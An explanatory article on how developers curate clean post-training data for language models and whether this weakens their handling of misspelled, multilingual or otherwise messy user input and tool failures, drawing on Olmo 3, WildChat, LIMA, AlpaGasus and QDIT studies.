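# Clean post-training data and how language models cope with messy real-world input

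## What clean training data means and what users and tools send

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chat assistants are language models that have had a further round of training, called post-training. Post-training uses much less data than earlier training, and developers choose that data more carefully. They favour well-written prompts and correct answers. For models that can call software tools, such as a search engine, they also favour records of tasks that succeeded.

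People who use the assistant write differently from its training examples. They misspell words, leave words out, switch languages mid-sentence and paste in long stretches of text, and the tools the assistant calls sometimes fail. Researchers disagree about whether careful selection of post-training data makes models handle such input worse. Some hold that clean examples are enough, some that variety matters more than polish, and some that training should include errors like those in real use. Most controlled experiments use open models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so their results may not apply to the systems that leading companies sell in late 2026.

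### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a model's parameters so that each next token in a text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two much shorter stages, one on selected material and one on long documents.

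Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, then trains the base model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the standard quantity that this training minimises. In simplified notation:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(response token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

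T is the number of response tokens in the dataset, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each of them. The prompt serves only as context. A misspelled training prompt therefore trains the model to give a particular response after a misspelled prompt, not to misspell. An error in the response is more serious, because training pushes the model to reproduce it. Tool results can also serve only as context. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training only on the assistant's turns, including tool calls, because training on the tools' replies as well hurt later results.

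Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Ettinger and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. Other developers first train a reward model on such pairs to score responses.

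In reinforcement learning, the dataset contains prompts and a way to score answers, which the model generates itself. Olmo 3 generated eight answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. A program checked mathematical answers and ran tests on code, while a second language model graded general chat.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, instruction tuning took 45.4 billion tokens for a model that reasons at length and another 3.4 billion for the direct-answer model built on top of it. Together that is less than 1% of the roughly 6 trillion tokens used in earlier training. The base model had already trained on a great deal of web text, including whatever misspellings survived the filters, so clean post-training data doesn't necessarily leave a model unable to read typos.

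### Four things called "clean"

Developers use "clean" to describe training data with well-formed prompts, correct responses, tools that always work, or a narrow range of tasks and languages. A dataset can have any of these properties without the others. In an invented training example, a user asks, "What will the temperature be in Lisbon tomorrow?" A weather tool returns 24 °C, and the recorded answer is 24 °C. Each row below changes one thing about this example.

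| Change to the example | What becomes messy | What stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt reads "wat wil the temprature be in lisbon tmrw" | Prompt | Response and tool |
| The prompt reads "Qual vai ser a temperature em Lisbon amanhã?" | Prompt | Response and tool |
| The recorded answer is 42 °C | Response | Prompt and tool |
| The tool times out, and the recorded answer tells the user that no forecast is available | Tool | Prompt and response |

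Input noise is errors and irregularities in the prompt, response noise is wrong or poor target answers, and tool noise is failed or cluttered tool results. The mixed Portuguese and English prompt counts as input noise. A prompt written entirely in good Portuguese contains no errors, and adding it to an English dataset makes the dataset more varied.

Data quality is how good single examples are by some stated score, and data diversity is how much of the range of tasks, wordings, styles and languages the whole dataset covers. A dataset of ten thousand flawless English questions about tomorrow's weather, all with correct answers and working tools, would have high quality but cover almost none of that range.

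Real datasets mix the four properties. The instruction data for Olmo 3 Instruct contains 302,406 prompts from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The Olmo team replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1, so the data pairs users' own wording with polished responses. For preference tuning, the team wanted some responses to be bad, and took many of the rejected ones from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

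Language coverage is an example of the fourth property. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of these models, describes an experiment that removed all multilingual data from instruction tuning because the base model had no multilingual training. The mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct does include multilingual data, with about 100,000 of its 2.15 million prompts coming from the Aya collection.

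### How developers curate

Curation commonly begins with removing duplicates, so that repeated prompts don't get extra weight in training. The usual tools, according to *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), are minhash, which compares compact fingerprints of texts, and methods that use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) or group similar texts into clusters. Chat logs need this step. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and had 2.3 million unique prompts after removing duplicates and empty strings.

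The Olmo team describes large-scale deduplication of its pretraining text. For post-training, it also removed material that matched at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. This step, called decontamination, protects the evaluation and does not affect how well a prompt reads.

Quality filtering comes next, by fixed rules or by a language model that scores each example. Ettinger and colleagues list six filters for their reasoning data, which they reused for Olmo 3 Instruct. They remove

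- sources with unsuitable licences or origins,
- truncated or empty answers,
- inaccurate answers and unsafe chats,
- mentions of other models and their date cutoffs,
- extreme repetition, and
- responses in which Chinese characters make up 5% or more.

None of the six filters checks a prompt's spelling or grammar, but they still removed a lot of text from real users. Of 74,997 newly added WildChat prompts, 36,417 survived, a loss of 51%, and the domain filter alone accounted for 48%. An older WildChat set lost 20%. Elsewhere, a set of 286,003 prompts about following precise instructions lost 53%, while a set of 224,448 synthetic prompts for the same skill lost 0.6%. The team also removed or thinned out topics such as requests for images and bare greetings. Filters that don't target messy prompts can still reduce their share of the data if they remove a larger proportion of real users' prompts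 than of other prompts. For preference tuning, the team capped WildChat at 35% of its baseline mix and joked in a footnote that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

GPT-5 rated each web-search question from 1 to 5 on whether it called for a long answer, whether the facts were verifiable and how much searching it needed, and the team kept only questions with a 4 or a 5. A question could pass despite bad spelling or fail despite good writing, so calling data "high quality" means little without saying what was scored. Researchers disagree about which scores are worth using, including whether to favor variety over polish.

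Rewriting affects input noise far more directly because it changes the user's words but keeps the task. The Olmo team had GPT-4.1 rewrite one set of chat prompts for clarity before reinforcement learning. A small model then answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts whose answers overlapped very little or very much with the reference answer. That set supplied 18,955 of the 171,950 prompts used in reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Instruct. Another 18,761 were English prompts that the team selected from WildChat, and it describes no rewriting of these.

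Developers curate tool-use data by trajectory, a record of a model's successive tool calls and their results. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on about 29,000 trajectories with real tools and 200,000 simulated ones. To make the simulated ones, the team gave language models the definitions of existing tools and had them invent the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the tools' replies. The team expected real environments to teach a model to handle unexpected errors, but used simulation as well because real trajectories are hard to collect in bulk. Where it had a correct answer to compare with, it dropped web-search runs that ended in a wrong one. It also replaced the fetched web pages with summaries by GPT-5, because whole pages were too long. As a result, the model was trained on tidier tool output than it will get from live web pages.

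Recipes from 2026 continue the practice. The filters in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* remove unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and repetitive loops of file inspection. *WEFT* (2026) describes a method that splits a long job into smaller tasks and checks each one. When an attempt fails, the system discards it, restores the earlier state and tries again, so the finished trajectory contains only attempts that passed. Some tool errors may still remain in the data. If a search times out and the model retries and gets the right answer, the run would pass a check on the outcome, and it would be a useful example of recovery.

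*Motif 3* (2026) describes running a preliminary model over unsuccessful trajectories to find the decisions where things tended to go wrong, then adding the resulting examples to the training data alongside complete trajectories.

### What people type

Two large public logs show what people send to chatbots. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similarly sized log from another chat service. Zhao and colleagues compare both with older instruction datasets.

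| Dataset | Writers of the prompts | Mean prompt length in tokens | Languages | English share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 1 | 100% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 70 | 65 | 78.0% |
| WildChat | Real users | 296 | 68 | 52.9% |

Chinese accounts for 13.4% of WildChat turns and Russian for 11.6%, compared with 2.5% and 2.8% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because the two logs differ this much, neither can be assumed to represent real prompts in general. The shares come from software that labels the language of each turn, so they do not show how many messages mix two languages.

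Prompt length varies even more than language. The standard deviation for WildChat prompts is about 1,600 tokens, over five times the mean, so a few very long prompts pull the average up. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, the longest prompts were mostly attempts to get around a model's safety rules, requests about code, or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text.

Measurements of errors are scarcer. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a rule-based grammar checker over 1,000 English conversations from the two logs, each with several turns on a single task. They also had language models play the user in the same scenarios. The error rate was 9.17 for real users and between 1.98 and 2.95 for simulated users based on GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. The published table gives no unit, so the rates can be compared with each other but can't be read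 as, for example, errors per hundred words. The checker also counts potential errors, some of which may not be actual errors.

Synthetic prompts can contain more errors than human ones. A simulated user based on GPT-5.2, with no detailed persona, had an error rate of 9.91, slightly above the human figure. But its errors were spread differently across conversations. Its distance from the human distribution was 4.02, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 1.87 for a model trained on real WildChat messages.

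*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) measures typos as the fraction of tokens that a spelling checker flags. It reports a nontrivial rate among WildChat users, who also often write in all lowercase or in mixed case. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the politeness measure was 11% for people and 44% for the default simulated user on the same tasks. Training prompts written by a language model may therefore be too polite as well as too well spelled.

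The logs have their own biases. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research finding that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge traffic spikes in the larger WildChat-4.8M release to prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. These prompts appear to come from programs, and the paper excludes all data from September 2024 onwards. The original WildChat log records how people wrote to chatbots in 2023 and early 2024. It shows that typos, lowercase text and many languages are ordinary, but it is weaker evidence of how common each is today.

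### Measuring the damage

Robustness is how little a model's performance falls when the input gets worse but the task remains solvable. If a typo turns "15% of 240" into "51% of 240", an answer of 122.4 is correct and shouldn't count against the model's robustness, even though the user meant something else.

Let C be a model's score on clean prompts and N its score on noisy versions of the same prompts. The absolute drop is C − N, in points. The relative drop is (C − N) / C, the same loss as a share of the clean score. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as these invented scores show.

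| Model | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 10 points | 12.5% |
| B | 40 | 32 | 8 points | 20% |

Model A loses more points, but model B loses a larger share of its original score. Reporting only one of these figures can make either model look more robust. Neither figure shows that model A remains far more useful on noisy prompts, so any comparison should include the raw scores. Guessing complicates the comparison further, because blind guessing earns 25 points on a test with four choices per question. On such a test, model B has lost 8 of the 15 points it had above chance.

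Averages can hide unreliability. The worst-case score takes several versions of each question and counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Suppose a model faces ten questions in three wordings each and answers eight correctly in each wording. Its average is 80%. If it fails the same two questions every time, its worst-case score is also 80%. If it fails two new questions in each wording, six questions have at least one failure and its worst-case score is 40%. Some researchers instead measure sensitivity, which is how much a model's behaviour shifts between prompts with the same intent. Chatterjee and colleagues use a sensitivity index that covers spelling errors, rewording and changes of format. A model with low sensitivity can still be consistently wrong.

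### Changing only the cleanliness

The causal question is how a model's behavior would change if only the cleanliness of its post-training data changed. Most convenient comparisons don't answer this because they change other things too. An assistant differs from its base model in far more than the cleanliness of its data. Alpaca and WildChat differ in their tasks, languages, prompt lengths and sources of answers, so if models tuned on them handle misspelled questions differently, any of these could be the cause.

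*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) presents a benchmark, built mostly around small models that handle images and text, in which every submission uses the same fine-tuning recipe and only the selected data varies. This isolates the effect of selection, but selection still changes several properties of the data at once. A filter that removes half of the WildChat prompts changes both which tasks remain and how well written the remaining prompts are.

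In a sharper experiment, researchers copy a dataset and add errors to some of the prompts in the copy, keeping the responses, tasks and number of examples the same. They train the same base model separately on each version, producing a clean-tuned model and a noise-tuned one, then test both on the same questions in clean and degraded form. In another invented example, if the clean-tuned model's score fell from 80 on clean questions to 70 on degraded ones, and the noise-tuned model's fell from 79 to 75, training with the added errors would have reduced the drop from 10 points to 4 but lowered the clean score by 1 point.

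Whether that one-point difference is real depends on the test. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GPQA, a one-point difference between single runs could easily be due to chance.

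## The view that clean, correct examples are enough

The case for clean post-training data rests on four claims. The model has already seen plenty of misspelled and informal text in pretraining, so it can read such text. Post-training mainly teaches it how to respond, for example in what format and tone. A small set of excellent examples is enough for that. Errors in the examples add nothing useful and may teach bad habits. If all four claims hold, developers can leave typos out of post-training data without making the assistant worse at reading them.

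The two middle claims come largely from *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). According to its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, turning the model into a helpful assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people.

### What pretraining teaches about messy text

Web text is full of typos, but developers clean pretraining data too. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite web pages in tidier styles and pretrained small models on the results. They worried that models trained on the rewrites would fail on users' typos, so they mixed original and rewritten text in equal parts.

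When Maini and colleagues left the original text out, models with 1.3 billion parameters became noticeably worse at predicting several kinds of text, including web pages and Hacker News posts. Yet on eight tests of general understanding, models trained on question-and-answer rewrites averaged 48.2% without the original text and 48.4% with it. They point out that the test questions are well written, which makes the effect harder to see. They did not measure typos separately, and they attributed the poorer predictions to missing special characters, tags and styles. Still, whether pretraining prepares a model for messy input may depend on how much messy text the developer kept, and standard tests could easily miss the difference.

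Models repair many typos internally. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept only the definitions it got right, then inserted a random character into an important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version.

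The researchers then switched off the 0.5% of neurons (individual units in the network) that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%, but accuracy on clean ones fell further, from 100% to 84%. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also handle general grammar and word structure. This is consistent with the idea that reading typos is part of ordinary language ability, though the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced that ability.

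### Translation models that became more robust

Stronger evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers had long thought models were very sensitive to spelling errors. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of system:

- OPUS models, which are small and trained from scratch on one language pair,
- NLLB, a translation model covering 202 languages,
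- TowerInstruct, an instruction-tuned language model built on Llama 2, and
- GPT-3.5.

They translated between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. In each test they corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words by swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, doubling a letter or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and fitted a straight line to the decline. The slope estimates how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for English to French.

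| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, dropped letter | Loss, doubled letter | Loss, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 233 million | 87.74 | 71.02 | 64.33 | 47.42 | 73.35 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | 21.81 | 21.56 | 3.60 | 25.07 |
| TowerInstruct | 7 billion | 88.79 | 18.70 | 18.64 | 2.88 | 27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 88.83 | 4.46 | 7.32 | 1.32 | 8.17 |

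The models score within about a point of each other on clean text. But when every word has swapped letters, the estimated relative drop is 81% for OPUS, 21% for TowerInstruct and 5% for GPT-3.5. None of the open models used techniques designed to make them robust. The same may not be true of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained that model.

In a set of Reddit posts that Peters and Martins also used, an estimated 2.18% of English words were misspelled. If the linear trend held at such low error rates and every error were a swap, TowerInstruct would lose about 0.4 points and OPUS about 1.5. Another test compared social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with hand-corrected versions. For English to German, using the uncorrected posts lowered estimated translation quality by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for TowerInstruct and 1.15 for GPT-3.5.

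The cause of the improvement is unclear. Size and training on many languages don't seem to explain it on their own. Swapped letters hurt the translations of M2M, another multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as those of OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the larger one. NLLB is also a dedicated translation model, so its robustness didn't come from general pretraining followed by light instruction tuning.

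The study is good evidence that models can come to tolerate typos without anyone deliberately training them to. But no two of its models differ only in how clean their post-training data was. The open models could also still improve with more training. Further training on Reddit posts raised NLLB's English-to-French score on such posts from 79.20 to 80.85, though the model may have gained more from learning Reddit's topics and style than from learning its spelling.

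### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open base model, on 1,000 examples. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share one style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for story ideas. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

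For Stack Exchange, they picked the highest-rated questions that made sense from the title alone and had a best answer with a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. These rules mostly concern the answers, and none covers the spelling of questions, although the sites' voters and moderators probably favour well-written ones.

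Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, as of April 2023. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca.

To find out why so few examples worked, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Each dataset below had 2,000 examples.

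| Training data | Prompts | Responses | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Stack Exchange | Varied | Selected for quality and style | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | High quality | 3.49 |
| Unfiltered Stack Exchange | Varied | Not selected | 3.33 |

Filtering raised the grade by 0.50, and Stack Exchange, the more varied source, scored 0.34 higher than wikiHow. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 left the grade roughly flat. The comparisons are imperfect because Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than variety, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and the filter selected questions as well as answers.

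The study did not measure performance on degraded prompts. Its test prompts were titles from Reddit and questions that the researchers wrote, and it included no deliberately misspelled copies. It therefore estimates something like C, the score on ordinary prompts, but not N, the score on noisy versions. Two models could win the same share of these comparisons and still differ greatly in how much typos lower their scores.

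Zhou and colleagues did test LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, and rated 45% of the answers excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures. Those prompts made unfamiliar requests, such as for a stand-up routine, rather than familiar requests that were badly written. The researchers also wrote that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and could give a weak response to an adversarial prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, credits LIMA with better generalization and compares learning from a few good examples to a student who can cope when exam questions are worded differently, but the LIMA paper did not include a test of reworded questions.

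One of the paper's smaller experiments fits less well with the view that clean examples are enough. The 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and retrained, it failed on 1 of 46. They took this to mean that pretraining had already taught the model to converse. That may be right, but the original training set still left the model weak in ordinary conversation, and adding example conversations largely fixed the problem. Clean training data could likewise leave a model weak at handling typos, and adding examples with typos could largely fix that.

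### How much post-training adds

Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong results from putting examples in a base model's prompt, without any tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research finding that tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of tokens that carry style.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found a serious problem with judging tuned models by preference. The study tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA-tuned copy answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test questions correctly, and the maths-tuned copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their responses using the same instructions as in LIMA, preferred the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4% of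 the time.

The same danger applies to noisy prompts, since a judge that rewards style may miss the error when a model misreads a typo and gives a polished answer to the wrong question. Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of several thousand. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

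A more recent defence gives the hypothesis a precise form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

T is a task, δ is the target score, θ stands for the model's parameters, and P is a program that adapts the model. P might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of parameter changes. C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches the target score. The hypothesis is then that C is small for many tasks that would be very complex without the model.

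Nobody can compute C exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on C. The base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, though that size doesn't include the work of finding the program. About 150 kilobytes was enough for 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

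Reaching a base model's best performance could take far more information. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes before its maths score stopped rising. After full post-training, very short programs were enough to reach strong scores, although the models' post-training data included training examples for the same maths test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore keep the idea that a little information can improve a model's performance a lot, but drop the stronger claim that it quickly brings a model to its best.

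Under their definition, a task includes a probability distribution over inputs, so maths problems full of typos are a different task from the same problems written correctly. The experiments used the standard versions, so the effect of typos remains unmeasured. A few hundred bytes may be enough for clean problems but too few for messy ones, or messy problems may need almost no extra bytes.

### Correct responses and clean prompts

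The best-known support for the claim that models learn bad habits from noisy data comes from filtering experiments. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5.

With GPT-4 as judge, the models trained on the filtered data beat those trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33 by majority vote. A random selection of 9,000 examples gave worse results, so the benefit didn't come from using less data. Training on all the selected examples also worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000 of them.

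Filtering also lowered MMLU scores, from 40.86 to 38.78 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 47.89 to 46.12 for the larger one. Gains on three other benchmarks were all under a point. The filter removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the data overall, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the smaller model's weak results on coding prompts.

Accuracy may not have been what mattered. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues simply took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Models trained on these consistently beat models trained on the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as judges. Either long responses teach more, or the judges rate them higher, or both.

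These experiments mostly tested the quality of responses. *AlpaGasus* instructed ChatGPT to rate the response, so a badly spelled prompt with an accurate answer could get full marks. A language model had also written Alpaca's prompts, so there were few human typing errors to filter out. The 0.50-point gain in LIMA also came from a filter aimed mainly at answers. These results are evidence that training needs correct responses, but they don't show that clean prompts do no harm, and they provide even less evidence about whether messy prompts would.

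Current teaching material makes it easy to confuse errors in prompts with errors in answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a "LIMA principle" that 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 "noisy" ones. It calls for accurate, well-formatted responses and varied tasks, but sets no requirement for spelling in prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) cites LIMA and several filtering studies as signs that much instruction data is of little use or even counterproductive, without separating the two kinds of error.

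In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) show that the "less is more" claim holds only under certain conditions. In their theoretical model, an imperfect selector chooses examples by difficulty and correctness, and whether a small selection beats the full dataset depends on the amount and quality of the data. They confirm the model's predictions on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Here too, the errors are in the labels, which correspond to the responses in post-training data.

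The idea has also spread to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *LIMI* (2025) reports a score of 73.5% on AgencyBench after training on 78 curated examples, compared with 47.8% for a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset. The two datasets differ in origin as well as size, so the 25.7-point gap can't be credited to curation alone. A small dataset wasn't enough by itself. On a separate group of benchmarks, a model trained on 260 examples from elsewhere scored 39.2%, while the LIMI model scored 45.9% higher in relative terms.

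The case against errors in responses doesn't apply to prompts, because instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce only the responses. A misspelled question followed by the right answer can give the model practice in understanding questions despite typos. It may add little if the model could already read the question, and it could mislead the model if the typo changes the meaning.

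## The view that variety matters more than polish

Researchers who favour variety argue that a strict quality filter also makes a dataset narrower. If unusual prompts tend to have weaker answers, a high cutoff removes a larger share of them than of common prompts. Rare requests then make up less of the data used to tune the model.

Suppose a test has 90 ordinary prompts and 10 unusual ones. Filtering the training data raises the model's mean grade on the ordinary prompts from 7 to 8 and lowers it on the unusual ones from 5 to 3. The overall mean rises from 6.8 to 7.5, so the filter looks like a success even though the model has become worse at a tenth of the prompts. If messy prompts are among the unusual ones, the model could become worse at them while the overall mean rises.

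The two camps agree on much. LIMA also favours varied prompts, and few people who favour variety want wrong answers in the data. The camps differ over what to give up when a dataset of fixed size can't have both the highest scores and the widest range.

### How Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning works

*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns the argument into a selection method called Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT). The method picks a small training set from a large pool, and a single weight controls how much diversity counts relative to quality.

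To measure diversity, the researchers convert each instruction into an embedding and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they point in different ones. For a selected set A from a pool V, the diversity is

d(A) = Σ (over every v in V) of max (over a in A) sim(a, v)

For each example in the pool, the formula finds the most similar example in the selection, then adds up these similarities. The total is high when everything in the pool has a close counterpart in the selection. This is the facility location function, which planners also use to place warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

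The quality score, q, comes from a model that rates an instruction and its response together. For the Alpaca dataset, Bukharin and colleagues reused the ChatGPT ratings from *AlpaGasus*. For other datasets they used a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then combine the two measures:

f(a | A, α) = (1 − α) × d(a | A) + α × q(a)

Here d(a | A) is how much adding example a would raise the diversity of the current selection A. The weight α ranges from 0, where only diversity counts, to 1, where only quality counts, as in *AlpaGasus*.

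The program selects examples greedily. It starts with an empty set, computes f for every example in the pool, adds the one with the highest value and repeats until the set is full. It recomputes the diversity gains after each choice because picking one example makes its near neighbours less valuable.

An invented pool of four examples shows the effect. The program must choose two.

| Prompt | Quality | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D |
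|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Write a cover letter for a teaching job" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B: "Write a cover letter for a nursing job" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: "Write a resignation letter for a teaching job" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D: "Why has my bread not risen?" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Let α be 0.7. Choosing A first gives a diversity of 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.8, so f = 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.47. The values for B, C and D are 1.40, 1.23 and 0.74, so the program takes A. The letters score well at this stage partly because each resembles most of the pool.

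A already covers the other letters well, so adding B in the next round would raise only B's own coverage, from 0.9 to 1. Adding D would raise the coverage of the bread question from 0.1 to 1.

| Candidate | Gain in diversity | f at α = 0.7 | f at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

At 0.7 the program narrowly picks the bread question, even though that question has the lowest quality score in the pool. At 0.9 it picks the second cover letter, as a pure quality filter would.

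### Average and worst-case results

Bukharin and colleagues used QDIT to select examples from five pools and tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each selection. They took 10,000 examples from each of three large pools: UltraChat (1.3 million conversations), LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a mixture of 270,000 examples that included Alpaca and Dolly. They also took 3,000 examples from Alpaca alone and 1,000 from Dolly alone. They set α to 0.9 for the mixture and 0.7 for the other pools. For comparison, they tuned models on random selections and on the highest-quality examples.

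Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, using prompts from five test sets. The winning score is

(wins − losses) / comparisons + 1

so 1 means a draw overall. To measure the worst case, the researchers computed the same score on only the hardest 10% of prompts, using a reward model's scores to decide which were hardest.

| Pool | Average: random | Average: quality only | Average: QDIT | Hardest 10%: random | Hardest 10%: quality only | Hardest 10%: QDIT |
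|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| Mixture | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Alpaca | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

QDIT has the best average score on every pool. On the hardest prompts, it beats quality-only selection on four of the five pools, all but the mixture, and its score across all five is 6.26% higher.

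The evidence that quality filtering alone harms worst-case performance is weaker. Quality-only selection did worse than random selection on the hardest prompts for two pools, and the difference for LMSYS-Chat-1M was only 0.005. Bukharin and colleagues also averaged the reward scores of each model's own worst 10% of answers. By that measure, quality-only selection beat random selection on all five pools, and QDIT beat quality-only selection by 5.2%. This measure may overstate how well both methods work, since they also used a reward model to select the training data for four of the pools.

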